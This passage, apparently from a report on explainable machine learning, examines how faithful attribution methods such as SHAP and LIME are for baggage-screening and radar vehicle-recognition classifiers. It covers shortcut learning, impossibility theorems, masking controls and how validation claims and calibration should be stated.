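$$y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3x_4$$

In the second equation, $x_3$ and $x_4$ affect the result only through their product, much as atomic number matters only in dense objects in the toy classifier. For each equation, the researchers made one dataset with independent inputs and one in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were perfectly correlated. They trained a random forest on 1,000 samples from each dataset and treated it as the black box. The methods they tested included LIME, SHAP and SHAP-Dep, a version of SHAP that models the dependence between features. These methods explain single outputs, so the researchers aggregated the explanations over the whole training set. They also tested Sobol' indices, which engineers use to divide the variance of an output among its inputs, and two importance measures for the forest itself, one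 of them permutation importance.

The explanations were most accurate when the inputs were independent and there was no product term, although LIME, SHAP and SHAP-Dep all underrated $x_2$. Correlation lowered the fidelity of every method, but the product term lowered fidelity more. With the product term, LIME, SHAP and the Sobol' indices underrated the two inputs that interacted and overrated the two that did not, and LIME did worse than SHAP. SHAP-Dep also did worse than ordinary SHAP when there was a product term, even though it treats correlation more carefully.

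The report's abstract states that all the methods gave explanations "incongruent with the ML model", and attributes this to the assumptions that features are independent and interact linearly. In the detailed results, however, the two forest importance measures had consistently high fidelity, and did exceptionally well when correlated inputs were combined with a product term. Both measures produce only global rankings, so they can't explain an alarm on one suitcase.

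The diagnosis is also less certain than the measurements. This test used TreeSHAP, which works directly on the branches of the forest and doesn't need a linear approximation. Some of the error may come from combining explanations of single outputs into one ranking. Some may come from the forest itself, because the true values come from the equation, and a forest trained on 1,000 samples may not have learned the equation exactly. High scores are also easier to get than they look. An explanation that gave each of four features a quarter of the credit would score 0.7 on a feature whose true share was 0.55.

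The same team then tried a realistic task, detecting malicious PDF files with a 500-tree forest that uses 135 features. Five cybersecurity experts gave their reasons for judging 20 files malicious or benign, and the team compared these reasons with the explanations. For one file, all five experts pointed to JavaScript code. TreeSHAP also ranked it first, while SHAP-Dep ranked the number of pages first. Overall, TreeSHAP matched the experts better, though often only on JavaScript. The team uses this comparison as further evidence of low fidelity, but it measures plausibility. If the forest relied on the number of pages, SHAP-Dep's explanation would be faithful even though it disagreed with the experts.

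Smith and colleagues conclude that current methods suit only very low-risk applications. Their evidence supports the narrower warning that LIME and SHAP can misstate feature importance when features interact or are correlated. Sensor data have both properties. The problem remains open in engineering. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the field and reports no new test, lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods often handle poorly.

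### What an attribution cannot reveal

Better software would not remove every such problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, the attribution alone may contain no information about how the model responds to a change in a feature.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs:

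$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

where μ is the distribution of reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A classifier with density as its only input shows why completeness causes trouble. Let the reference be 0 and the suspect block's density be 1, and compare four possible classifiers:

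| Score at reference | Score at block | Attribution to density | Effect of slightly raising the block's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Score rises |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Score falls |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Score rises |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No change |

The classifier in the second row is quite realistic. If it is designed to detect materials within a range of densities, its score will rise towards the middle of the range and fall beyond it. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that a higher density gives a higher score, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that density is irrelevant.

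Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this. They choose any behaviour they like near the input, then change the function farther away until the attribution takes any value they like. This requires some reference inputs outside that neighbourhood and a family of models flexible enough to allow these changes. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

Now suppose an analyst uses attributions to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with a feature. Let the sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a falling score, and the specificity its worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. The theorem is

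$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the rule correctly identifies every falling model at least 90% of the time, it correctly identifies some rising models no more than about 10% of the time. The analyst could do as well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "falling" at random 90% of the time. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, which an engineer needs to know about a baggage tag.

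This is a worst-case result over all the models in the family. A network trained on real luggage is not an arbitrary member of that family, so the theorem doesn't imply that every attribution misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at averages too. In a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image results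 apply less directly to coloured overlays, because the features were single pixels and an officer looks at whole regions, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

Some inferences survive. If the model is linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, an analyst can simply run the model many times. If the score can't change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random trials within a range δ will detect that a feature can move the score by ε with probability

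$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and will never raise a false alarm about a feature with no effect. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. The number grows exponentially when features have to change together. For ten pixels that might hold a watermark, the authors put it at roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can do that quickly, but somebody has to decide beforehand which ten pixels to suspect.

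*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. That would suit the toy classifier, where half of the suspect block's gain over an ordinary object comes from density and atomic number together and can't sensibly be credited to either alone.

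### Rudin's argument and a reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. Her core argument, which Hatherley and colleagues quote, is that an explanation matching everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. If people still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin prefers that developers use models people can read directly when the stakes are high.

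Her argument applies to an explanation that stands in for the model, as LIME's weighted sum does. It doesn't show that every statement about a model is partly false. For example, "Giving this block an ordinary density cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.1" is exactly true of the toy classifier, though it describes only a small part of what the classifier does. The statement becomes dangerous only when somebody applies it to a different bag without checking.

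Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations even when they are false as well as incomplete. They point out that science depends on idealised models that are untrue, and that people rely on human experts whose accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate. An approximation can still give users a practical understanding of how a system behaves. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how changes to a model's input would affect its output.

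Bilodeau and colleagues showed that some attributions can't guarantee this ability. The two findings are compatible because the theorem covers the worst case for a user who sees only the attribution, while people in an experiment face particular models and bring their own knowledge. But a benefit found with one model may not appear with another. Engineers can safely use a simplified model of a bridge because somebody has measured where it stops being accurate. The comparison with science supports explanations that have been checked similarly, but most overlays on a screening console come with no statement of where they fail.

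### Readable models and explanations with guarantees

If a model is simple enough to read, as the threshold rules in older explosive detectors were, nobody needs a separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it. However, Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models can struggle to match the accuracy of black boxes. How much accuracy a readable model would lose on cluttered X-ray images would have to be tested, and the loss may differ between a detector that works from a few measured densities and one that has to find a folded knife.

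Even readable models such as decision trees can also produce explanations with any amount of redundant material, as Marques-Silva (2022) reports in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. For example, a tree might test whether an object is heavy and then whether it is dense, but alarm on every dense object. The path for a heavy, dense block would read "heavy and dense, therefore alarm", although its weight made no difference.

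Marques-Silva advocates explanations that a computer can prove correct. An abductive explanation, for "why?" questions, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation, for "why not?" questions, is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the output to change. With the alarm threshold at 0.6, the abductive explanation for the toy classifier's alarm is the block's density and atomic number together, since neither is enough alone. If the threshold drops to 0.4, density alone guarantees the alarm, because a dense object scores at least 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.2 in both cases, so they can't show this difference.

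Heuristic methods offer no such guarantee. Marques-Silva gives an example of an explanation consistent with both approving and declining a loan. Proving an explanation correct requires automated reasoning software, and the survey lists efficient algorithms for model families such as decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which are far simpler than a large image network. For complex models, some researchers compute the explanation on a simpler approximation, but the proof then applies to the approximation rather than the original model. A guarantee over every possible input also covers bags that could never exist, unless someone specifies which combinations of features are physically possible. A proof that the system will alarm also does not show that the alarm is correct.

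### Explanations from an interested party

In the cases so far, the person producing the explanation has wanted it to be true. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, and the standard example is developers debugging their own model. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Most of Bordt and colleagues' examples involve loans and similar decisions, but a vendor selling a screening system to an airport is in a comparable position whenever it uses the explanation to help sell the system.

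The provider chooses which of several equally accurate classifiers to build, as well as the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. Each choice can be defensible and still change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. On a credit dataset, a common black-box model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can determine which explanation is correct, because a complicated model has no unique true reason to compare them with.

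A reassuring explanation is evidence in a system's favour only to the extent that a bad system would have been less likely to produce one. If the provider could choose among dozens of explanations, it could probably have found a reassuring one for a bad system too, so the explanation is weaker evidence even if the provider never lies. A buyer can restore some of its value as evidence by fixing the method, settings and reference before seeing any results.

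Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that an examiner must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs even to check whether an explanation is consistent with the system. An examiner with that access can ignore the explanation and test the system's behaviour directly, on cases of their own choosing. That seems right when the question is how the system behaves. It is less clearly right when the examiner doesn't know which behaviour to test, since an overlay on a baggage tag might suggest an experiment nobody had thought of. In an adversarial setting, though, the vendor has little reason to supply that overlay.

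### Written rationales

Newer screening models can produce explanations in sentences. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates text in reply. In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) present a vision-language model of the same name for baggage screening. It can describe a scan, locate an item the user names, and answer questions about the bag. They trained it with 46,642 captioned X-ray scans. The captions record details such as a threat's position, its orientation and what covered it.

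The captions were based on how the team had packed and scanned each bag, so they describe the contents, not how any classifier reached a verdict. A model trained on them learns to write similar descriptions. If it writes that a bag is suspicious because of a blade under a laptop, that explanation is another output generated from the same image as the verdict. It may describe the bag correctly and still be wrong about what triggered the alarm.

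An explanation may also be wrong about the bag. In captions shown by Velayudhan and colleagues, the general-purpose models GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed a blade in one scan and a 3D-printed gun in another, while LLaVA-NeXT described baggage scans as medical images. The wrong captions were as fluent as correct ones would have been. Those models are old now, and two scans are too few to estimate error rates.

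The tests for overlays also work for written rationales, with small changes. If the rationale mentions a blade, an analyst can remove the blade from the image and compare the effect on the verdict with the effect of removing something the rationale doesn't mention. A model that writes its verdict before its reasons can't have used the written reasons to reach the verdict. If the reasons come first, the analyst can edit them and let the model continue from the altered text to see whether the verdict changes. If it stays the same across different edits, the written reasons probably had little influence on it.

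## What follows when the highlighted features look right or wrong

Even when an explanation passes its faithfulness tests and an expert finds the highlighted features sensible, the classifier may not work. A Sandia study of explosions came close to concluding from such evidence that its classifier worked, so it is a good case for working out how much an expert's approval adds.

### An expert's verdict on explosion signatures

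A video of an explosion can yield a curve of the flash's brightness over time. The curve depends on the device, and analysts currently use heuristic algorithms or expert review to infer the device from the curve. Goode and colleagues instead simulated 10,000 curves of 1,000 time points each and trained three neural networks, one for each of three device characteristics, which the paper doesn't name. One characteristic affects the early brightness, the timing of the first peak, and whether the curve has three or four peaks. Another affects brightness throughout, and the third affects both brightness throughout and the timing of every peak.

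The networks received each curve as a set of weights on principal components. The team trained them on 7,225 curves, and they performed well on the other 2,775. To measure each weight's permutation importance, the team shuffled it ten times. The important components were all among the first four of 1,000. For example, the component that averages brightness over the curve was important for the characteristic that affects brightness throughout. The team showed these findings to a subject-matter expert, who confirmed that the important components capture the kind of variation each characteristic should cause.

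The paper concludes that the networks are "using trustworthy aspects of the signatures". Its introduction goes further and says that the explanation and the expert's verification together lead to "trust in the model", although the expert judged only the features.

The expert was also almost certain to approve. The team generated the curves from the scientific understanding of how each characteristic affects them, and the expert presumably judged the components by the same understanding. In such simulated data, hardly anything can predict a characteristic except the effects that the simulation gave it, so a network that predicts well must be using some of those effects. Real videos, by contrast, also differ in camera, distance and weather. If one camera had filmed every device of one type, a network could have learned to recognise the camera.

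The same group has since applied a version of the method to explosives in hyperspectral CT. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Functional Data*, Goode, Tucker and colleagues (2026) claim more modestly that their method helps people understand which characteristics of the curves are useful for prediction. According to a slide from Sandia National Laboratories, the scanning technology records more than 100 images at once, each for a different band of X-ray energies, and can support "above 90% accuracy" in separating similar materials.

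These features are physically relevant, since a material's absorption at each energy depends on what it is made of. But a figure of "above 90%" still allows almost one error in ten. Sandia also obtained its results with explosive simulants, which are harmless substitutes. The slide puts the technology at readiness level 4 on a scale that runs to 9, and lists long scanning times and bulky equipment among the limitations. So although the features are sensible, the error rate on real luggage is still unknown.

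### The argument premise by premise

To get from "the highlighted features look right" to "the system is reliable", someone has to establish at least four things:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the model really does use the highlighted features.
2. Those features have a physical link to the threat.
3. The model weighs the features correctly and alarms at the right point.
4. The signals it meets in the field resemble the data used to build and test it.

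An expert's approval supports only the claim that the highlighted features are physically linked to the threat. It isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, because a false explanation can look as sensible as a true one. Testing whether the model weighs its features correctly requires comparing its outputs with known answers. Checking whether field signals resemble the data requires evidence from the airport or battlefield, because an explanation describes only the model.

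Together, the four premises imply only that the classifier does about as well as its features allow. Some toiletries resemble explosives in density and atomic number, so a classifier that weighs both features well can still confuse them, and someone still has to measure the error rate.

Counting errors on test cases is more direct because it requires only one of the four premises, that the test cases resemble those in the field.

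### A good feature with a bad threshold

In the earlier illustration, the scores of harmless bags centre on 0 and those of threats on 3.7. A threshold of 2.05 catches 95% of threats and flags 2% of harmless bags. If somebody sets the threshold at 4.5 instead, detection falls to 21%.

Changing the threshold would not change the explanations, because an attribution method divides up the score, which the system computes before it applies the threshold. For any given suitcase, a detector with a well-chosen threshold and one with a badly chosen threshold would produce identical overlays, and an expert would approve of both.

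The bad detector might even make a better impression in daily use. Out of a million bags containing ten bombs, it would alarm on about two bombs and three or four harmless bags, and the other eight bombs would go onto aircraft. But well over a third of its alarms would be real, compared with one in 2,100 at the original threshold, and every alarm would highlight a block of about the right density.

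A counterfactual example would show roughly where the threshold lies, but an engineer needs the scores of some real threats to know that it is in the wrong place.

### An odd feature that works

Radar images of vehicles illustrate the opposite mistake. A radar beam that hits a tank from above and to one side can't reach the ground immediately behind it, so the image has a dark shadow there. An overlay that highlights the shadow looks like an error because the shadow isn't part of the tank. But its outline depends on the tank's shape, so a network can reasonably use it. In the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined, the shadow accounted for 20% to 33% of the Shapley values.

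Suppose a baggage detector responds to the streaks that very dense objects can leave elsewhere in a CT image, and a large test on representative luggage finds that it catches 99% of threats with a false alarm rate of 1%. An expert may find the overlays absurd. The measured rates still stand, but the overlays are a reason to ask whether the link between streaks and threats will last. The streaks come from the physics of the scan, so the link should hold until the manufacturer releases software that removes them. The detector may then stop working.

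A baggage tag has no comparable link to explosives. It is a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the collected data but has no stable link to the threat. Experts need to understand the sensor and how people collected the data to tell a shortcut from a feature that merely looks strange. Without that knowledge, they can mistake either one for the other.

### Radar networks that recognise the grass

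The ground around parked vehicles is probably the best-studied shortcut in military sensing. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images of the ground from radar echoes. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken with the radar pointing 17° below horizontal, then names the vehicles in images taken at 15°. Deep networks now get about 99% right.

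In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much of that score comes from the vehicles. Shaya trained a modern image network on the full images three times, from different random starts, and got an average accuracy of 99.1%. Shaya then blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 image, removing the vehicle and leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. New networks trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

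A preprint by one person calls for some caution, but the code is public, and the MSTAR result repeats one that other researchers had found with older networks. Blacking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels gave 74.9%, hardly more than the larger square did. The frame's usefulness therefore seems to come from the ground itself rather than from bits of vehicle or shadow at the edge of the mask.

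All of MSTAR's vehicles stood on flat grassland. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation still affect the radar echoes. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch, and the training and test images of that type show similar ground, a network can learn to identify the type by its patch. The collection details that might confirm this are not public.

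Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy. The explanations revealed that for six of the ten vehicles, the network relied on clutter, the radar term for the ground and everything else around the target. The accuracy figure didn't reflect this because the test images shared the same clutter. But Schumacher and colleagues had already shown in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods exploited the shared clutter.

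Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for eight networks whose test accuracies ranged from 93% to 98%. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy alone would have picked the network that gave clutter the most weight.

Li and colleagues also tested a possible cause. They compared the average brightness of the target with that of the clutter, using the signal-to-clutter ratio

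$$\text{SCR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean pixel value of the target}}{\text{mean pixel value of the clutter}}$$

and found that its pattern across the vehicle types was much the same in the training images as in the test images. A network could therefore learn that a certain ratio indicates a certain vehicle. When they rescaled the clutter at random, so that every type had ratios in the same narrow range, clutter's share fell. That supports brightness as one cause. Networks with many parameters continued to rely on clutter, presumably because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

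### What happens on new ground

MSTAR can't show how these networks would do on other terrain. ATRNet-STAR, a newer public dataset, has images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Shaya first used the dataset's standard random split, in which the same scenes appear in training and testing. Shaya then ran a harder test, training networks on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and testing them on vehicles in a factory area, an urban area and woodland. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the networks in each row were trained and tested on the same kind of input.

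| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle blacked out | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Only the vehicle's square | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The accuracy of the full-image networks falls from 96.8% in familiar scenes to 22.8% in new ones. Networks that received only the square around the vehicle reach 30.8% in new scenes, and they outperform the full-image networks in all three. The background improved accuracy in familiar scenes but reduced it in new ones.

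The results in the table don't support blaming the whole collapse on the background, because removing it recovers only 8 points of a 74-point loss. Networks given only the square around the vehicle also lost most of their accuracy, falling from 94.7% to 30.8%. The ground may still account for some of that drop, because the square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only about 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square is not vehicle. The 96.8% may also overstate accuracy, because it comes from images held out from the training scenes, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

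Still, this is strong evidence against inferring that a classifier is reliable because its highlighted features look sensible. Any overlay for these last networks would have to be on the vehicle or right beside it, since the rest of the image is black. An expert would find little to object to in such an overlay, even though the networks are wrong 69% of the time.

Another of Shaya's experiments suggests a shortcut that an overlay might not reveal even in principle. Networks trained on images of all 40 vehicle types taken at 15° were right 22.4% of the time when tested at 60°. Shaya then added training images at 60° for 30 of the types, keeping the total number of images per type the same. Accuracy on the other 10 types fell to 9.0%. The networks misidentified 89.5% of these vehicles as one of the 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from guessing evenly among all 40.

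Shaya thinks the networks had learned to treat the look of a steep-angle image as a sign of those 30 types. Much of that look appears on the vehicle itself, for example in which surfaces reflect strongly. An overlay highlighting the vehicle would therefore seem right even though the network was partly responding to the viewing angle rather than the vehicle type.

### Retraining and masking are different tests

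A masking control hides part of the input and measures the accuracy that remains. People do this in two ways and often treat the results as interchangeable.

Shaya retrained the network for each kind of input, so the 73.3% shows that the ground carries information about the vehicle type, but not that the network with 99.1% accuracy uses it. That network was trained separately and could in principle have learned to recognise vehicles by their hulls and ignore the ground.

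To find out what a particular network uses, an analyst has to hide part of the input without retraining the network. Shaya reports that Belloni and colleagues did this on MSTAR. Removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and masking the target cut it to 27%. Shaya's retrained networks reached 98.5% using only the square around the vehicle. That square therefore contains almost everything a network needs, but Belloni and colleagues' classifier had also learned to depend on the clutter.

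Masking without retraining has the same weakness as a deletion test, because some of the fall in accuracy to 33% may come from the network reacting to the hole in the image. Geng and colleagues avoided holes by swapping in clutter from elsewhere, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The networks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that blacking out the clutter overstates how much a network depends on it.

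Shaya concludes that SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, relies on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs. The two had the same accuracy on full MSTAR images, but with the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X reached 79.2%, 6 points more than the other network. This shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else. A test on the version trained with full images would be needed to tell whether it also does so when the vehicle is visible.

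The change of scene does provide evidence that the full-image networks used the ground. In new scenes, they did 8 points worse than the networks that received only the vehicle's square, whereas they should have done about as well if they had ignored the ground.

Shaya recommends that papers on radar recognition report accuracy on the background alone and on the target alone, alongside the main accuracy figure. This requires two extra training runs, while masking the inputs to an existing network requires none. A mask cut to the vehicle's outline would reveal its shape, so Shaya used a square of fixed size and also trained networks on the square's position alone. Those networks got 5.2% on ATRNet-STAR's random split, so the position revealed very little.

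Baggage screening could use the same controls. An engineer could erase the threat from every threat image and count the remaining alarms. If the edited images still triggered alarms much more often than images of ordinary harmless bags, the detector would be responding to something else that the threat bags had in common. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) write in *CRaFT-XDet* that baggage detectors can mistakenly rely on scanner characteristics and background context, and that post-hoc explanations give limited assurance against this. They state this as a motivation for a new detector rather than as an experimental result.

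### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A masking control only works if somebody knows what to hide. On MSTAR, the background was an obvious candidate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, where the person looking at the explanations does not know which spurious correlation to look for.

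They used medical images and dog photographs, and created the faults themselves. In one task, a network had to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, so the network could learn the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had taken the bait, they added the artefact to images that the network had not assigned to the tagged class *j*, and measured how often its output changed to *j*:

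$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{output is } j \text{ with the artefact} \mid \text{output is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those below 0.1 for every artefact and class counted as normal.

The researchers then measured how visually similar the attribution maps were to a map showing only the tag. On the index they used, values above 0.75 are high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. For tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. So the maps did point to the tag, at least for someone who knew to look at tagged images.

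But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. The normal network's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same comparison. For gradient maps on the dog photographs, the normal network scored 0.76 and the faulty one 0.71, so the false indication was slightly stronger than the true one. An engineer who trusted such a map could reject a sound network. No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

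The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user specifies with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers specified them, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false indications than the attribution maps. If the list of concepts left out the artefact, TCAV's results for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output. It also helped only someone who knew which artefact to look for.

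Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1, "definitely not" recommending the model for deployment, to 5, "definitely". About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
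| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the flawed model. The other explanations moved the median response to the middle of the scale, but training-point ranking did the same for the normal model, so the shift looks more like general doubt than detection of a flaw.

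Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They first criticised the similarity measures, one of which compares the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the artefact, to represent a user who doesn't know about it. In a test with made-up maps, perfect explanations scored 0.991 on this measure and pure noise scored 0.996, so it barely separates the two and is of little use for judging real explanations.

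Cardozo and colleagues' alternative replaces the human observer with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple images of geometric shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on explanations from the other 60. With attribution maps, it was right between 72% and 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98.7% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing on either set. On the second set, it did nearly as well with images that had no artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to the artefact. The researchers could see nothing in those maps that would have shown a person which networks relied on the artefact.

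This shows that reliance on a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, but it doesn't give an airport a way to find unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from networks built with the same artefact it then had to detect, so whoever built them already had to know the shortcut. It is an open question whether such a classifier would detect a different shortcut in a large network trained on real luggage.

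### What it means to find nothing

One example is enough to show that a network uses a shortcut. When an overlay highlights a baggage tag, an engineer can move the tag to harmless bags, and if those bags start to trigger alarms, the fault is confirmed. But no number of sensible-looking overlays can show that a network uses no shortcuts, because that would require ruling out every feature that might separate the classes, including blur, scanner noise and features nobody has named.

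A clean explanation can still lower the odds of a particular fault. Let *p* be the probability that a shortcut is present before anyone looks, *s* the chance that the explanation reveals it if it is there, and *q* the chance of a false indication if it is not. After an explanation that shows nothing wrong, the probability is

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

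In an invented example with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, *s* might be 0.9 if the engineer suspects the tag and examines tagged bags. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 5%. If nobody suspects a particular feature, *s* might be only 0.25, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 29%. A clean explanation is stronger evidence against a shortcut when the search was more likely to find one, and it is no evidence when *s* equals *q*.

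An alarming explanation also needs a follow-up test. By the same figures, an overlay that highlights a suspected tag raises the probability of a shortcut to about 66%, which is enough to justify an experiment but not to reject a system.

Shaya suggests several ways to make radar networks depend less on the ground, including penalising them during training for attention outside the vehicle's box. A network trained this way would probably produce overlays on the vehicle because of the penalty, so the overlays would no longer be much evidence that it had stopped using shortcuts. To check for shortcuts, Shaya proposes changing the scene and measuring the accuracy again.

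## What validation establishes, and how many tests it takes

Changing the scene and counting the errors again is one way to validate a classifier. The count is useful only if people know what it covers, and a sentence like "the system detects 95% of threats" leaves most of that out. A complete validation claim has five parts:

1. The system version, including the scanner it runs on and the alarm threshold.
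2. The threat set, meaning the types, sizes and forms of threat that the claim covers.
3. The conditions, such as the kind of luggage and how people pack it.
4. The error rate, for example a detection probability of at least 0.95.
5. The confidence with which the test supports that rate.

A full claim might read: "Version 4.2 on scanner model X, with its threshold at 2.05, detects at least 95% of sheet explosives above the minimum mass in ordinary checked suitcases, with 95% confidence." The operator needs a similar claim about false alarms.

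*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) bases a safety argument for driving software on a claim like this. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The measured error rate applies only to those streets, so someone also has to make sure the component is used only there. All the test images contain a stop sign, because the claim is about misses. In a worked example with 100,000 such images, the component has to miss fewer than 149.

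If the true detection probability were below the claimed one, a test with 95% confidence would give such a good result no more than 5% of the time. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon et al., 2024) describes confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the claim is correct. This is a common shorthand, but that probability also depends on how good such systems usually are before testing.

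### Verification, benchmark scores and calibration

Verification only confirms that the system matches its specification, for example that the scanner runs the version the laboratory tested. A classifier can pass every such check and still miss most bombs, because the specification may describe a bad classifier.

A benchmark score compares methods on a shared dataset. For X-ray detectors that draw boxes around objects, the usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. A box typically counts as correct if it names the right type of object and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Researchers then vary the minimum confidence score for keeping a box and plot precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for one type of object, and mAP is the mean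 over all types.

mAP summarizes performance across many thresholds, but an installed system runs at one, so its mAP gives neither its detection probability nor its false alarm rate. Many benchmarks can't be used to measure a false alarm rate because they contain no harmless bags. These include several of the best-known public datasets, such as OPIXray and HiXray, according to Velayudhan and colleagues' comparison. In *PIDray*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) noticed that models trained mostly on images of threats make many errors on bags without threats, and added 76,809 harmless images to their dataset.

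Calibration concerns the probabilities that a model states. A model is well calibrated if, among the bags to which it gives an 80% chance of holding a threat, about 80% do. A common measure sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

where bin *b* holds $n_b$ of the *n* predictions, $a_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $c_b$ is their average stated probability.

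A calibrated model can be useless. If one bag in 100,000 holds a threat, a model that gives every bag a probability of 1 in 100,000 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two bags apart. A model can also lose its calibration without getting worse at separating threats from harmless bags. Suppose a model was trained on a collection in which half the bags held threats, and its probabilities were accurate for that collection. If it is then used where one bag in 100,000 holds a threat, a bag it rates as 90% likely to hold one has an actual probability of about 1 in 11,000.

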